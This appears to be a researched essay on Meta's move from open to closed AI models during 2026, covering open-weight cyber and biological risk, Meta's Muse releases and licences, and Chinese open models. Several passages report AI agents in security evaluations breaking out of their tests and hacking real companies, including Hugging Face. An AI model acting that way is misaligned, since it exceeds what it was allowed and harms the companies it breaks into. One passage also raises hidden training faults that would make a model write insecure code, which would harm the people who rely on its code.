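No provider of GLM-5.3, including Zhipu, refused the work or stepped in. Part of the problem was Zhipu's carelessness, since a closed model with equally careless oversight would have served an attacker just as well. But openness makes the problem much harder to correct, because if Zhipu started watching its customers closely, they could rent the same model from another company or run it themselves.

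### Attacks in the autumn of 2026

For most of the year, defenders' repairs were easier to see than any surge in attacks. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that by late September software makers were issuing fixes at a record rate, but no matching rise in attacks had yet appeared. In early November Richard Horne, chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that the developers of the Linux kernel had repaired more than a thousand flaws in one month. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, though Horne warned that one might come.

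Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, with incidents in several sectors. This does not contradict the earlier reports, because the NCSC said none of the weaknesses being exploited were new, so attackers were mostly not using the flaws AI had just uncovered. They were finding old mistakes faster, such as a forgotten password or key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

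According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC attributed the lower cost of attacks to software that directs AI agents through a break-in, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell access to models without permission. Security teams originally made the attack software to test their own defences. The NCSC had earlier forecast that capable open models would make it easier to build tools for both attack and defence.

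This is the best evidence so far that criminals are using open models, but some attackers used resold access instead. Withholding open weights would therefore not have prevented the whole rise, and the NCSC gave no figure for how much of it involved open models. When a company finds a reseller, it can close the account, an option it doesn't have with weights it has already released.

Other reports are harder to interpret. Axios wrote in August that "open-source AI agents" had taken part in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, but the phrase may describe the software that directs the agents, which can be open source even if the model is closed.

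The NCSC also said that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. That supports Zuckerberg's view that defence can succeed, but not his view of how, because the NCSC meant ordinary protections that organisations could have adopted before anyone published a language model. The attacks do most harm where nobody has done this work. An owner can use a cheap open model to search for the same forgotten key in minutes, just as an attacker can, but someone has to think of running the search and then replace the key.

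In April, some people warned that it would be catastrophic if criminals got a model like Mythos Preview. In early October, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models and generally supports them, wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos Preview's level, that anyone had been able to download it for over a month, and that there was little public evidence of much change. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open model.

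This is useful evidence against the most alarming predictions, but it is weaker than he suggested. Epoch scored GLM-5.3 at 160, still below Mythos Preview's 165. More importantly, defenders had spent the months between April and GLM-5.3's release using Mythos to look for flaws. If Anthropic had published Mythos in April, attackers would have had it before any of that work was done. The quiet month may therefore show that the head start was valuable rather than unnecessary.

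A wave of disclosures of serious software flaws, including some in the programming platform GitLab, became known as "Black October". Afterwards, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted, "I'm nervous about it." He now expected a period of expensive, hard work on software, and said "fine" was perhaps not the right word for it. He also pointed out that for the Firefox attack to work, a criminal still has to get people to visit the page.

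### Hugging Face and the defenders

In his essay, Zuckerberg gave one recent example of open models helping defenders. He wrote that companies handling security incidents, such as Hugging Face, had relied on these models "to patch vulnerabilities".

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, the best-known website for sharing AI models.

Zuckerberg did not name the open models or describe the repairs, so his sentence alone is weak evidence. But a company in that position has reasons to want open weights. People investigating a break-in have to give the model hostile code and records that may contain passwords. A closed model may refuse to handle the code, and its developer receives the records. AISI counts private use among the benefits of open models. A company that OpenAI's agents have just attacked also has a reason not to depend on OpenAI.

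A model that never refuses is useful to defenders because it will examine attack code for them, but it will also do so for criminals. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in its tests, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

One incident cannot show that openness makes society safer. Hugging Face might have done as well with a closed model, and it has far more expertise than the small organisations Zuckerberg had in mind when he wrote of securing "the long tail of systems".

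By far the largest defensive result was the 10,000 flaws that Anthropic's partners found with a closed model. The record number of fixes in 2026 is therefore good evidence that capable AI helps defenders, but not that defenders need access to a model's weights. Small organisations benefit when they install the repaired software, whether or not they have a model.

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, explained in September why defenders may, for now, gain less from AI than attackers. An attacker can tell at once whether a break-in has worked, so an AI agent can try repeatedly and learn from its failures. A defender rarely gets such a clear signal. Defenders also work on systems in use, where a bad repair can do as much damage as an attack, so a person has to weigh each change and take responsibility for it. Chismon called this gap "an inconvenient truth", Martin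 reported.

This is a problem for Zuckerberg's claim that defenders will win because they have more computing power. If a network manager can safely approve only ten changes a day, a model that proposes a thousand does not make the network a hundred times safer. But Chismon's point applies mainly to organisations that run software. Organisations that write software can test a repair on a private copy first, which may be why they have sped up so much more than their customers.

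### The break-in by Meta's own model

Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that a Meta model hacked another company in early August 2026, days before Zuckerberg published his essay. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute counted at least three recent cases of AI models hacking companies and asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable.

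The incident is weak evidence about open weights, though its timing was embarrassing. Martin reported that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer. They mostly got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI keep their leading models closed. The fault lay in agents that went beyond their tests and in test environments that failed to contain them, and no criminal had downloaded the models or removed their safeguards.

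Such incidents make it harder to accept that a powerful model is safe as long as a responsible company keeps it private, a point similar to Zuckerberg's warning about labs that keep their best models for themselves. But they also make publishing a model look riskier, because many people who run copies of an open model will have much weaker containment than Meta or OpenAI.

### Biology

The biological evidence comes from experiments rather than actual attacks. The Next Web reported that in SaferAI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the leading closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on biological tasks, and refused none of the tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. The lack of refusals doesn't show whether its answers would have helped anyone in a laboratory.

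Hong and colleagues tested that more directly in a randomised trial published in February 2026. They gave 153 novices a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory and randomly chose which of them could use AI models from mid-2025. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be more able or determined than those who do not. Access to the models made no significant difference to whether people completed the tasks. The result fits what one of the LWN readers had argued in 2024, that practical work is a bigger obstacle than knowing the science.

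The trial found no significant difference, but it was too small to rule out that the models helped. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI doubled the share of people who finished, from 10 to 20 per cent. A trial of 153 people, split about equally into two groups, would more often than not find no significant difference. The result is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models could not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but the models may have had a smaller effect that would still matter if many people tried.

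The study also tested models that are now old. By mid-2026 the best open models were only months behind the best closed ones, so anyone could download a more capable model than the participants had used. Later models may be better at working out why an experiment failed, which is the help a beginner needs most and the point on which Patel had pressed Zuckerberg in 2024. The participants were also novices, whereas Meta's 2025 safety framework also covered skilled groups trying to make more dangerous weapons. Such groups might need less help, or a different kind of help.

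The trial compared people who had AI with people who did not, so it measured the effect of having a capable model, regardless of who controls it. To measure what open weights add, researchers would have to give some participants a current open model with its safeguards removed and others a closed model with its safeguards working. If both groups did equally well, withholding the weights would offer no protection.

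## August to December 2026: new open models, a closed leading model and the Chinese lead

In his August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg promised to open some of Meta's models but did not say how the company would choose them. Its releases over the next ten weeks suggest how it did. Meta published a small model straight away, and a large one only once it had better models to sell.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Weights | Details |
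|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August | Closed | Powers Meta's programming agent, Muse Code |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August | Open | 30 billion parameters, Apache 2.0 licence |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | By 2 September | Closed | Meta would not say whether it would open the weights |
| Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | 12 October | Closed | Meta's most capable models |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October | Open | 816 billion parameters, Muse Model License |

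### Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open

Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model distilled from a larger Muse model, on the same day as the essay. Hugging Face (2026) recommended it for private work such as programming, analysing documents and running a personal assistant. Its weights take up 60 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on a single H100 chip, or 15 gigabytes at half a byte, which fits on a good laptop.

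Glimmer's licence was a bigger change for Meta than its size. Apache 2.0, a standard software licence, lets anyone use, modify and sell the work for any purpose and with any number of users. Glimmer therefore passes the Open Source Initiative's older test, which Llama had failed. The licence also partly addresses Ben Goertzel's complaint that Meta was distributing access but keeping the power. People who download Glimmer need nothing more from Meta, but the model is much smaller than those Meta runs on its own servers.

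According to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2*, Alexandr Wang said in August that Meta would also publish a version of Muse Spark 1.2. That version, Muse Spark Open, is a mixture-of-experts model like Llama 4. It uses 42 billion of its 816 billion parameters, about 5 per cent, for each token. It accepts text, images, audio and video, and can take in up to a million tokens at a time.

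Meta got the model running on two linked Mac Studios, Apple's most powerful desktop computers. Each can have 512 gigabytes of memory, so the pair can hold 816 billion parameters at about one byte each. The speed depends mainly on how fast the chips can read the parameters they need for the next token. These active parameters take up 42 gigabytes, and Apple's M5 Ultra chip reads 1,200 gigabytes a second. If the two machines take turns, they can produce at most about 29 tokens a second (1,200 ÷ 42), which is faster than most people read. Llama 3.1 405B, which uses every parameter for every token, would produce about three.

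In 2024 no household could run a leading open model at a useful speed. Two such computers are still an extravagant purchase for a family, but a small firm could buy them and keep its data on the premises. Meta wrote that it believed in a future for everyone, including the freedom to run advanced models at home. People need open weights to do that, since a free app doesn't let them run the model themselves.

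Meta gave the model extra safety training before publishing it, and advised developers to add their own guardrails. Some observers suspected that the training had damaged the model, because it scored below Muse Spark 1.3, which was already on sale. Lambert thought they should have compared it with Muse Spark 1.2. It scored about one point below that version on the general index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently.

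Meta said the model had met the release thresholds in its safety framework. It put detailed results in the document released with the weights and promised a full evaluation report "soon". Because open weights can't be withdrawn once they are released, the full report should be published before them.

### The Muse licence

Meta released Muse Spark Open under a new licence with "limited commercial terms", rather than the licence it used for Glimmer. Riley (2026) reports in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* that developers can adapt the model or build it into their own software without paying. A company needs a separate agreement if it sells the model as a hosted service and has had more than $20 million in gross revenue over 12 months. Lambert instead gives the threshold as $20 million a month across a company's entire business. A cloud company that hosts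 the model and has revenue of $100 million a year would need Meta's agreement by Riley's account but not by Lambert's.

On either account, the clause gives Meta some control over companies that resell its model, which protects the paid service it launched in July. The new threshold affects far more companies than Llama's limit of 700 million monthly users, which applied to only a few very large ones, because it covers businesses of ordinary size. The clause does not seem to have kept hosts away, since Meta listed seven on the day of release, including Together AI, Groq and Nebius, a Dutch company in which Meta is a large investor.

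The licence also requires products built on the model to carry a label naming it, and it forbids military use and use in critical infrastructure. Lambert points out that the terms extend to the model's outputs and to models derived from it, so developers cannot be sure that they may train another model on Muse Spark Open's outputs, a technique Meta had just used to make Glimmer. These terms are hard to reconcile with the August essay, in which Zuckerberg wanted the law to protect the right to learn from anything one can observe.

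Lambert expected many developers to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations. He wrote that almost nobody had complied with the similar label that Llama required, and that licences had not so far decided which models people adopted. He still called complicated terms an unnecessary risk for a company trying to win users back. The terms are probably more likely to deter banks and other large firms, whose lawyers read licences, than individual programmers. Chinese developers do not always offer simpler terms. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, has also tried requiring a label, and other prominent open developers use revenue thresholds to get a share of what hosts earn.

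### The models Meta kept closed

Meta released Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full three days before Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes them as the company's most capable models, with state-of-the-art results on personal and professional agent tasks. They are meant to keep track of what matters to a user and work steadily towards the user's goals. This is the personal agent that Zuckerberg describes in his essays. Developers can pay to use Muse Wonder through the Meta Model API but cannot download it.

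Fried (2026), in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, called the launch an important test of Meta's spending on AI. Meta seems to have passed. Lambert placed the two models behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on standard benchmarks, and about level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Meta had last been that close to the frontier in July 2024 with Llama 3.1, then its best model, and it published that model's weights on the day of the announcement.

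Wang told Bloomberg in an interview that, for security and performance reasons, Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, and that it wanted to keep offering good open alternatives (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). This was a plainer statement of policy than any Zuckerberg had given. In July 2025 he had said only that Meta would be careful about what it opened, and that it had always kept some models closed.

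Meta's own framework could support security as a reason, but Meta would need to show that a version of Muse Wonder fine-tuned for dangerous work had failed its tests. "Performance" is harder to interpret. Zuckerberg had said in 2025 that some models were too big for most people to run. If Wang meant the same, Muse Spark Open is a counterexample, since it is twice the size of the largest Llama 3.1 and Meta had just run it on two desktop computers. If he meant that Meta wanted to keep its lead in performance to itself, the reason is commercial and contradicts what Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 about how little a company loses by giving a model away.

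Kitson saw a conflict with Zuckerberg's warning that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the warning was about models that nobody outside the laboratory can use, and Meta sells Muse Wonder to developers. The conflict is clearer with Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open, where the company wrote that it wanted "everyone to have access to the best models". By then, at least two other Muse models were better than Muse Spark Open.

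The European Union's AI Act gives Meta a further reason to divide its models this way. The law exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, but only if they pose no systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable systems. Constantin (2026), in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*, argued that the exemption rewards this split. The argument works well for Glimmer but is doubtful for Muse Spark Open, which may be large enough to pose a systemic risk and whose licence restricts who may sell it and what people may do with it.

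### How long Meta waited

Gizchina's *Meta's Muse Code launches at 20x price cut* (2026) dates the closed release of Muse Spark 1.2 to 5 August. Meta published the model's weights 71 days later. Developers had by then waited 190 days for a large open Muse model, counting from the release of the first Muse Spark in April. Glimmer had no such delay because it had no closed release of its own.

Meta waited ten weeks before giving the model away, slightly longer than the two-month lead that Zuckerberg had called incredibly valuable in August. The delay therefore fits his later argument better than his earlier one. It also gave Meta's customers, and anyone defending a network, some time with the model before attackers could strip its safeguards.

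One release does not establish a schedule, though. When Muse Spark 1.3 came out, Meta declined to tell Constantin whether it would ever open the model (*Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). A company choosing a model to build on for the next three years could not tell whether the next open Muse would arrive in ten weeks or not at all, an uncertainty Linux users never faced.

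### Against the Chinese models

Meta called Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model. It also claimed that the model rivalled leading Chinese models and in some cases beat them, according to The Straits Times' *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026).

The first claim was true by a wide margin in October. In Meta's own results, which Riley reported, Muse Spark Open scored 61.8 on JobBench, a test of agents. Inkling, from the American startup Thinking Machines Lab, scored 31.1, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 27.2.

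Meta had built Muse Spark Open for both coding and agents, and its results against Chinese models were mixed. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding test, it scored 76.4, behind Moonshot's Kimi K3, which scored 85, and also behind Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. On MCP-Atlas, it scored 89.2 and beat every rival in the comparison. In that test, a model gets a task in plain language and has to work out which of 220 software tools to use, and in what order. This skill is useful for an agent that books travel or updates a company's records.

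Developers choose which tests to publish, so independent scores are more useful. On Artificial Analysis's index, Lambert placed Muse Spark Open somewhat above GLM-5.2, near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and behind Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Zhipu had released GLM-5.2 in June, and Moonshot had released Kimi K3 on 16 July. So when Muse Spark Open came out, the best American open model scored below a Chinese model released three months earlier.

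Lambert was nonetheless encouraged. He judged that the gap between the best American and Chinese open models had shrunk by roughly half in many ways, and that American models had gone from largely irrelevant at the cutting edge to "behind but relevant". He gave some of the credit to Beam, the first model from the American company Reflection. Without Beam and Muse Spark Open, he wrote, more than twenty Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one. He also warned that the gap had narrowed partly because Moonshot and Zhipu had released nothing major since the summer, so the new American models were competing with Chinese ones that were months old.

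Moonshot had a better model by December. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, used Artificial Analysis's scores to estimate how many months open models trailed the best publicly available closed models. He put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind on 3 December, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. Ergo had overtaken Meta's Muse Spark Open within seven weeks of the Meta model's release.

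Raschka's estimate also gives a rough idea of how far Muse Spark Open trailed the best closed models at its release. If his six months count back from 3 December, closed models had reached Ergo's level by early June. Muse Spark Open was no better than Ergo, so it was at least four months behind when Meta published it in mid-October. The largest Llama 3.1 model had been only slightly behind the best closed models at its release.

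How much a gap of a few months matters depends on the task. When models improve quickly, a model three months newer can finish a long programming job that the older one fails halfway through, but may be no better at drafting letters. The gap also varies by subject. In October, Epoch AI had estimated that the best open model was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, about twice Raschka's later figure for general ability. Raschka compared only released models, so his figure leaves out any that closed companies had built but not released.

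Zuckerberg's 2024 forecast had mixed results. Open models had stayed within a few months of closed ones for two years, which many people had doubted they could do. But the closest open models were Chinese, and American open models trailed them by about as much as the Chinese models trailed the best closed ones.

### Which models people build on

Clegg's argument was about which models the world's developers would use, and the best model is not always the most used. The usual evidence is Hugging Face's count of how often computers download each model's files. *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), by Caroline Meinhardt and colleagues at Stanford University, reported that Chinese developers' models accounted for 17.1 per cent of downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, and American developers' models for 15.8 per cent. Much of the rest went to independent developers and volunteer groups, many of whom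 repackage large companies' models.

A lead of 1.3 percentage points is small, and downloads are a crude measure of use. An automatic test that downloads a model every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a cloud company may download the same model once and serve it to a million customers. The count also favours developers who publish many small models, as Alibaba does, because more people have computers that can run small models.

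Derivative models are better evidence, because somebody had to choose a base model and then work on it. Meinhardt and colleagues report that 63 per cent of new derivatives on Hugging Face in September 2025 were built on Chinese models. This lead is much larger than the one in downloads, and it came only eight months after DeepSeek released R1. But a count of derivatives still gives a student's weekend experiment the same weight as a system that a hospital relies on.

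Lambert wrote in October 2026 that Western open models get "astonishingly more adoption" than Chinese models of the same size and ability, even though the Chinese ones usually come out first. If he is right, many developers use Chinese models because no Western model is as good, and would switch if one were. American companies could then win users back by coming close to the Chinese models, even without overtaking them. Muse Spark Open tested this, because Lambert thought it good enough for much of the work that businesses were giving to open models.

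### The House chairmen's report

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open models. The Record described it in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairmen found that both startups and large companies were adopting these models because they were cheap, easy to customise and capable. They named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, a popular programming tool.

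Such cases add little to download counts, but one company's choice of model can affect many people. A programmer in Ohio who pays an American company for Cursor may be using a Chinese model without having chosen it.

The chairmen called the trend a security risk. A Chinese model could have a hidden fault from training, such as writing insecure code in certain circumstances. This is a more serious possibility than data collection, the usual worry about Chinese apps, because a downloaded model that runs on American computers does not send its users' data to China. The chairmen also warned that removing the models later would take years. Replacing a model in one product is usually quick, but a company that has fine-tuned a model would have to fine-tune its replacement too, and a government agency may not know which of its suppliers' products contain a Chinese model.

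They recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. Fortune (2026) reported that Zuckerberg had rejected restrictions on foreign open models as ineffective in his August essay. He wanted instead to remove the obstacles holding back American ones.

The two positions are closer than they sound, since both call for better American open models and the chairmen did not propose to stop Airbnb or anyone else from using Chinese ones in ordinary business. Zuckerberg's objection that restrictions would leave Americans with worse AI and fewer suppliers is a strong argument against a general ban. It is weaker against a rule for power stations and defence contractors, where a hidden fault could do enormous damage and the buyer can afford a closed American model instead. For the rest of the economy, Lambert's observation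 about adoption supports Zuckerberg's position. If companies prefer Western models whenever the quality is similar, they should switch to a good American release without any law requiring it.

However, Muse Spark Open could not replace Chinese models in many of the places from which the chairmen wanted to remove them, because Meta's licence forbids military use and use in critical infrastructure. In 2024 Meta exempted American defence agencies and their contractors from similar terms in Llama's licence, and it could do so again. Without an exemption, a power company that followed both the chairmen's proposed rule and Meta's licence could use neither Kimi nor Muse Spark Open.

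### Clegg's forecast two years on

In November 2024 Clegg predicted that a global open standard for AI models was likely to emerge, with or without the United States. He was right that developers around the world would build on open models and that China would invest heavily in supplying them. But no single standard had emerged by December 2026. The lead among open models kept changing, from Zhipu in June to Moonshot in July, back to Zhipu in August, and to Moonshot again in December.

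Users can switch between open models because much of the surrounding software works with any of them. On its first day, Muse Spark Open ran on vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, three free programs that also run Chinese models. Switching away from Linux or Android, Clegg's examples, is much harder.

The Chinese lead is therefore real but less secure than Clegg feared. Chinese companies supply the best open models and, according to 2025 figures, most new derivatives are built on Chinese models. These companies lead because they release better models more often, and they would lose that lead if they stopped, much as Meta lost its lead after Llama 3.1.

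In October, Wang expected open-source AI to dominate the industry and, in Kitson's paraphrase, thought the centre of gravity of its development had to "remain" in the United States, as if it were still there. He also expected developers in China to use Muse Spark Open, and welcomed foreign adoption of its core principles. Clegg had likewise hoped that a model's values would spread with it, but Chinese developers can fine-tune Muse Spark Open as easily as anyone else.

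The closest thing to an open standard in AI is PyTorch, a free programming framework for building models. Meta's researchers created it and later handed it to an independent foundation. Meta recommends that developers use it to customise Muse Spark Open, and DeepSeek and Alibaba build their models with it too.

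## Why Meta changed course: four explanations compared

In July 2024 Meta announced its best language model and published the weights the same day, but in October 2026 it kept its best model closed. There are four possible explanations. Zuckerberg may have believed in openness throughout and made an exception for dangerous models. He may have been trying to lower the price of his rivals' main product. Meta may have wanted openness because it was behind its rivals, and wanted it less as it caught up. Or Zuckerberg's beliefs may have been sincere but changed with the company's interests.

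Little is public about how Meta decided on the Muse releases, so the explanations have to be tested against which models it opened, when, and under what licence.

### An exception for danger

If Zuckerberg believes in openness except where a model is dangerous, Meta should open every model that passes its safety tests, soon after finishing it and with few commercial conditions. It should close a model because of what the model can do, regardless of how Meta is doing against its rivals. It should also give that reason publicly, since the reason isn't embarrassing.

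There is good evidence that the belief is real. When LeCun discussed joining the company in 2013, ten years before Llama, he asked whether it would publish its AI work. Zuckerberg told him not to worry, because "We already open-source our platform software and everything," Goldman reported. In an interview described in ITPro's *‘I find it a pretty big turnoff’*, Zuckerberg objected to companies that "hoarded" AI to build one central product.

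Zuckerberg also described the exception early, to Fridman in 2023 and to Patel in April 2024, when closing a model would have brought Meta no obvious income. Others reached a similar view, including Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who became a major funder of AI safety work. He told Goldman that he did not oppose open models but thought it wrong "to keep releasing ever more powerful versions".

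Meta's stated safety reasons have not always been its only ones, though. It said it restricted the first Llama to prevent misuse, but LeCun said at the time that it did so because "people threw vitriol at our face" when Meta last offered everyone a language model.

Zuckerberg also gave an organisational reason for the long pause in open releases. In Meta's August 2026 essay, he wrote that the company would resume releasing open models "now that Meta Superintelligence Labs are up and running". Rebuilding the organisation explains the year in which Meta had no new flagship to publish, but not why Meta kept Muse Spark closed once it was finished.

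### Making rivals' product cheap

Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, thought Zuckerberg wanted to stop one or two companies from controlling access to AI. He told Goldman that Meta could do this by "commoditizing the market", which means turning a distinctive product into one that many sellers offer at about the same price.

Suppose a rival charges $10 for work that costs it $4 in computing (both numbers are invented). If Meta publishes an equally good model, any cloud company can offer the same work for slightly more than $4. The rival has to cut its price and loses most of the $6 that would have paid for its next model. With less money, it is less able to build an app that competes with Meta's. Meta loses nothing as long as it sells no access itself. Once it sells access, publishing the model means giving up its own $6 on every sale.

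A company with this strategy should open its strongest model immediately and let almost anyone host it, because competition between hosts lowers the price. It should become more restrictive when it starts selling access.

Zuckerberg was open about Meta's commercial interest in the policy. He wrote in 2024 that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue, and he told Patel that Meta would keep giving models away as long as that helped Meta. But Abhishek Nagaraj, a business professor at Berkeley, called Meta's reasons for opening Llama "the big puzzle" and told Goldman that the policy was "hard to justify" on purely economic grounds.

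In late 2024 Meta expected capital spending of up to $40 billion for the year. For 2026 it expected $130 billion to $145 billion, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. In the second quarter of 2026 Meta took in $59.36 billion from advertising but had only $784 million in free cash left after capital spending. This gives Meta a strong incentive to earn money directly from its models.

However, Meta does not seem to be protecting its income from selling tokens. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’* reported that users of Meta's new personal agent, also called Muse, would get roughly 100 million tokens a week for free. At the price Meta charges developers for Muse Spark 1.1, that many tokens would cost at least $125. Zuckerberg planned for Meta to take "a very small cut" of the purchases the agent makes. So Meta probably has more to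 lose from a rival agent built on its best model than from a cloud company reselling the model.

In April 2024, Zuckerberg told Patel that giving a model away would be harder to justify if the model became the product. In October 2026, he and Wang discussed Muse Wonder on the podcast Cheeky Pint, and one chapter of the recording is titled "Why the model is the product".

### The strategy of a company that is behind

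In *Why I don't trust Mark Zuckerberg and his "AI future for everyone"*, the author and former technology analyst Josh Bernoff (2026) argued that technology leaders keep their products proprietary, while competitors who are behind "always argue for open standards" because open standards erode the leaders' advantage. He put Meta in the third tier of AI companies, below OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. He wrote that Zuckerberg's call to distribute superintelligence widely was exactly what a third-tier company would say.

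Dave Lee of Bloomberg wrote more bluntly that Meta lacked an "all-powerful closed AI model" only because it had "failed to build a competitive one" (quoted in The Week's *Meta: Zuckerberg’s plea to liberate AI*).

Opening a model helps a trailing company in several ways. Outsiders improve the tools around the model, developers get to know it, and researchers may prefer to work at the company. Shweta Khajuria, an analyst at Wolfe Research, told Goldman that Meta would have taken much longer to catch up if it had kept Llama closed. A leader that opens its model gets some of the same help but also gives its competitors a better model than their own. Zuckerberg made almost the same argument about Meta's server designs to investors in January 2025.

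Meta should therefore open its best models while it is behind, and keep them closed or delay opening them as it catches up. In 2024 the technology writer M.G. Siegler thought Zuckerberg had a good argument for openness "right now in this particular arms race", but expected the race to slow eventually.

Lee's remark looked more plausible two months later, when Meta kept Muse Wonder closed even though it was a competitive model. Zuckerberg's timing is harder to fit with Bernoff's principle. He told the journalist Alex Heath that he published the essay in August because Meta was "very close to having substantially stronger models" and he wanted people to understand his values first (Heath 2026, *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto*). If Meta favoured openness only because its models were weak, he should have been promoting it less by then.

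But the essay was mainly about access to agents, which Meta could provide with closed models, and in it he promised only "some" open ones. In September he told Heath, "It's not that everything we do is open source either," The Next Web reported. As Meta caught up, he still praised openness but promised less of it.

### Beliefs that follow interest

Motivated reasoning is the tendency to look harder for reasons to believe what is convenient, and to accept them more easily, so a person can argue for whatever suits them without lying. If Zuckerberg reasons this way, Meta's releases should follow its interests, and his sincere account of what is safe or wise should change along with them, tending to do so without his noticing.

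The clearest case is that he thought a lead was worth little while Meta was giving away its best model, but very valuable once Meta was selling it.

His forecasts also narrowed. In January 2025 he had high hopes for both Llama and open models in general that year. After Llama 4 disappointed, he told Patel that it had been "a very good year for open source overall" and that open models were on track to become the most used. He may have been right about that, but he no longer defended his claim about Llama.

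He has also become less forthcoming about Meta's interests. PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in his 2026 essay but found no mention of advertising, profit, Facebook or Instagram. A statement of principles need not discuss the author's business, but he spent much of the 2024 letter explaining what Meta would gain from openness.

However, Zuckerberg described the exception for dangerous models before Meta had much use for it. He may have held the same belief throughout but emphasised it only when it was useful, which would explain why it is missing from the July 2024 letter. This would be a milder kind of motivated reasoning, and it fits the record better than the idea that he invented a new belief in 2025.

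### Six decisions

| Decision | Exception for danger | Making rivals' product cheap | Strategy of a company that is behind | Beliefs that follow interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, July 2024: opened at once | Fits: Meta's tests found no significant added danger | Best fit: close to the leading paid models and free for most companies | Fits: Meta was slightly behind | Fits: Meta had no sales to lose |
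| Llama 4, April 2025: two models opened | Fits | Fits, though the models were too weak to hurt the leaders much | Best fit: Meta was well behind | Fits |
| Muse Spark, April 2026: closed | Fits if biological and chemical risk was the reason, which Meta did not say | Worst fit: Meta was not yet selling access, and most outsiders could not buy it | Worst fit: Meta was still behind | Fits: Meta was about to start selling access |
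| Muse Glimmer, August 2026: opened under Apache 2.0 | Best fit | Fits for small models | Fits: it could win back developers | Worst fit: no term protects Meta's income, though little was at stake |
| Muse Spark Open, October 2026: opened after ten weeks | Worst fit: the limits on larger hosts do nothing for safety | Fits in part: larger hosts need Meta's agreement | Fits: Meta had better models by then | Fits: the licence protects paid access |
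| Muse Wonder, October 2026: closed | Fits if an open version would have failed Meta's tests | Poor fit: it would have hurt rivals' prices most | Fits: Meta had nearly caught up | Best fit: openness now had a price |

Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark closed is the hardest one for both purely competitive explanations to account for. Llama 4 and Muse Spark both trailed the leading models, yet Meta released only Llama 4 with open weights. Meta may already have been planning to sell access to Muse Spark, which it began to do three months later, or it may have expected to catch up soon. Either possibility would make a commercial explanation fit, but only by assuming plans that Meta had not announced.

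Danger is a plausible explanation for the April decision, because Meta had rated Muse Spark's biological and chemical abilities as likely to be high-risk before safeguards. But if the first Muse Spark was too dangerous to publish, something must have changed by October, when Meta opened a version of a later model, Muse Spark 1.2. Meta had added safety training, though users can remove that. Strong Chinese models had also come out, so an open Muse would have added less to what people could already download. Meta could have settled the question by publishing tests of an open version of the first Muse Spark.

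Llama 3.1 and Muse Wonder are the most useful pair to compare because both were close to the frontier when they came out. Meta's position in the race therefore cannot by itself explain why it opened one and closed the other. Between 2024 and 2026, the models became more capable of harm, their cost rose several times over, and Meta began selling access. Any of these changes could have led Meta to close Muse Wonder. Because they all happened over the same two years, the six decisions are not enough to tell whether Meta was sincerely making an exception for dangerous models or making a commercial decision that it also had safety reasons to make.

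Investors' reactions do not help distinguish between the explanations either. Meta's shares rose about 4 per cent on the day it launched Muse Wonder, according to AsiaOne's *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models to challenge Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Investors may have liked the closed weights, or just the news that Meta had a strong model.

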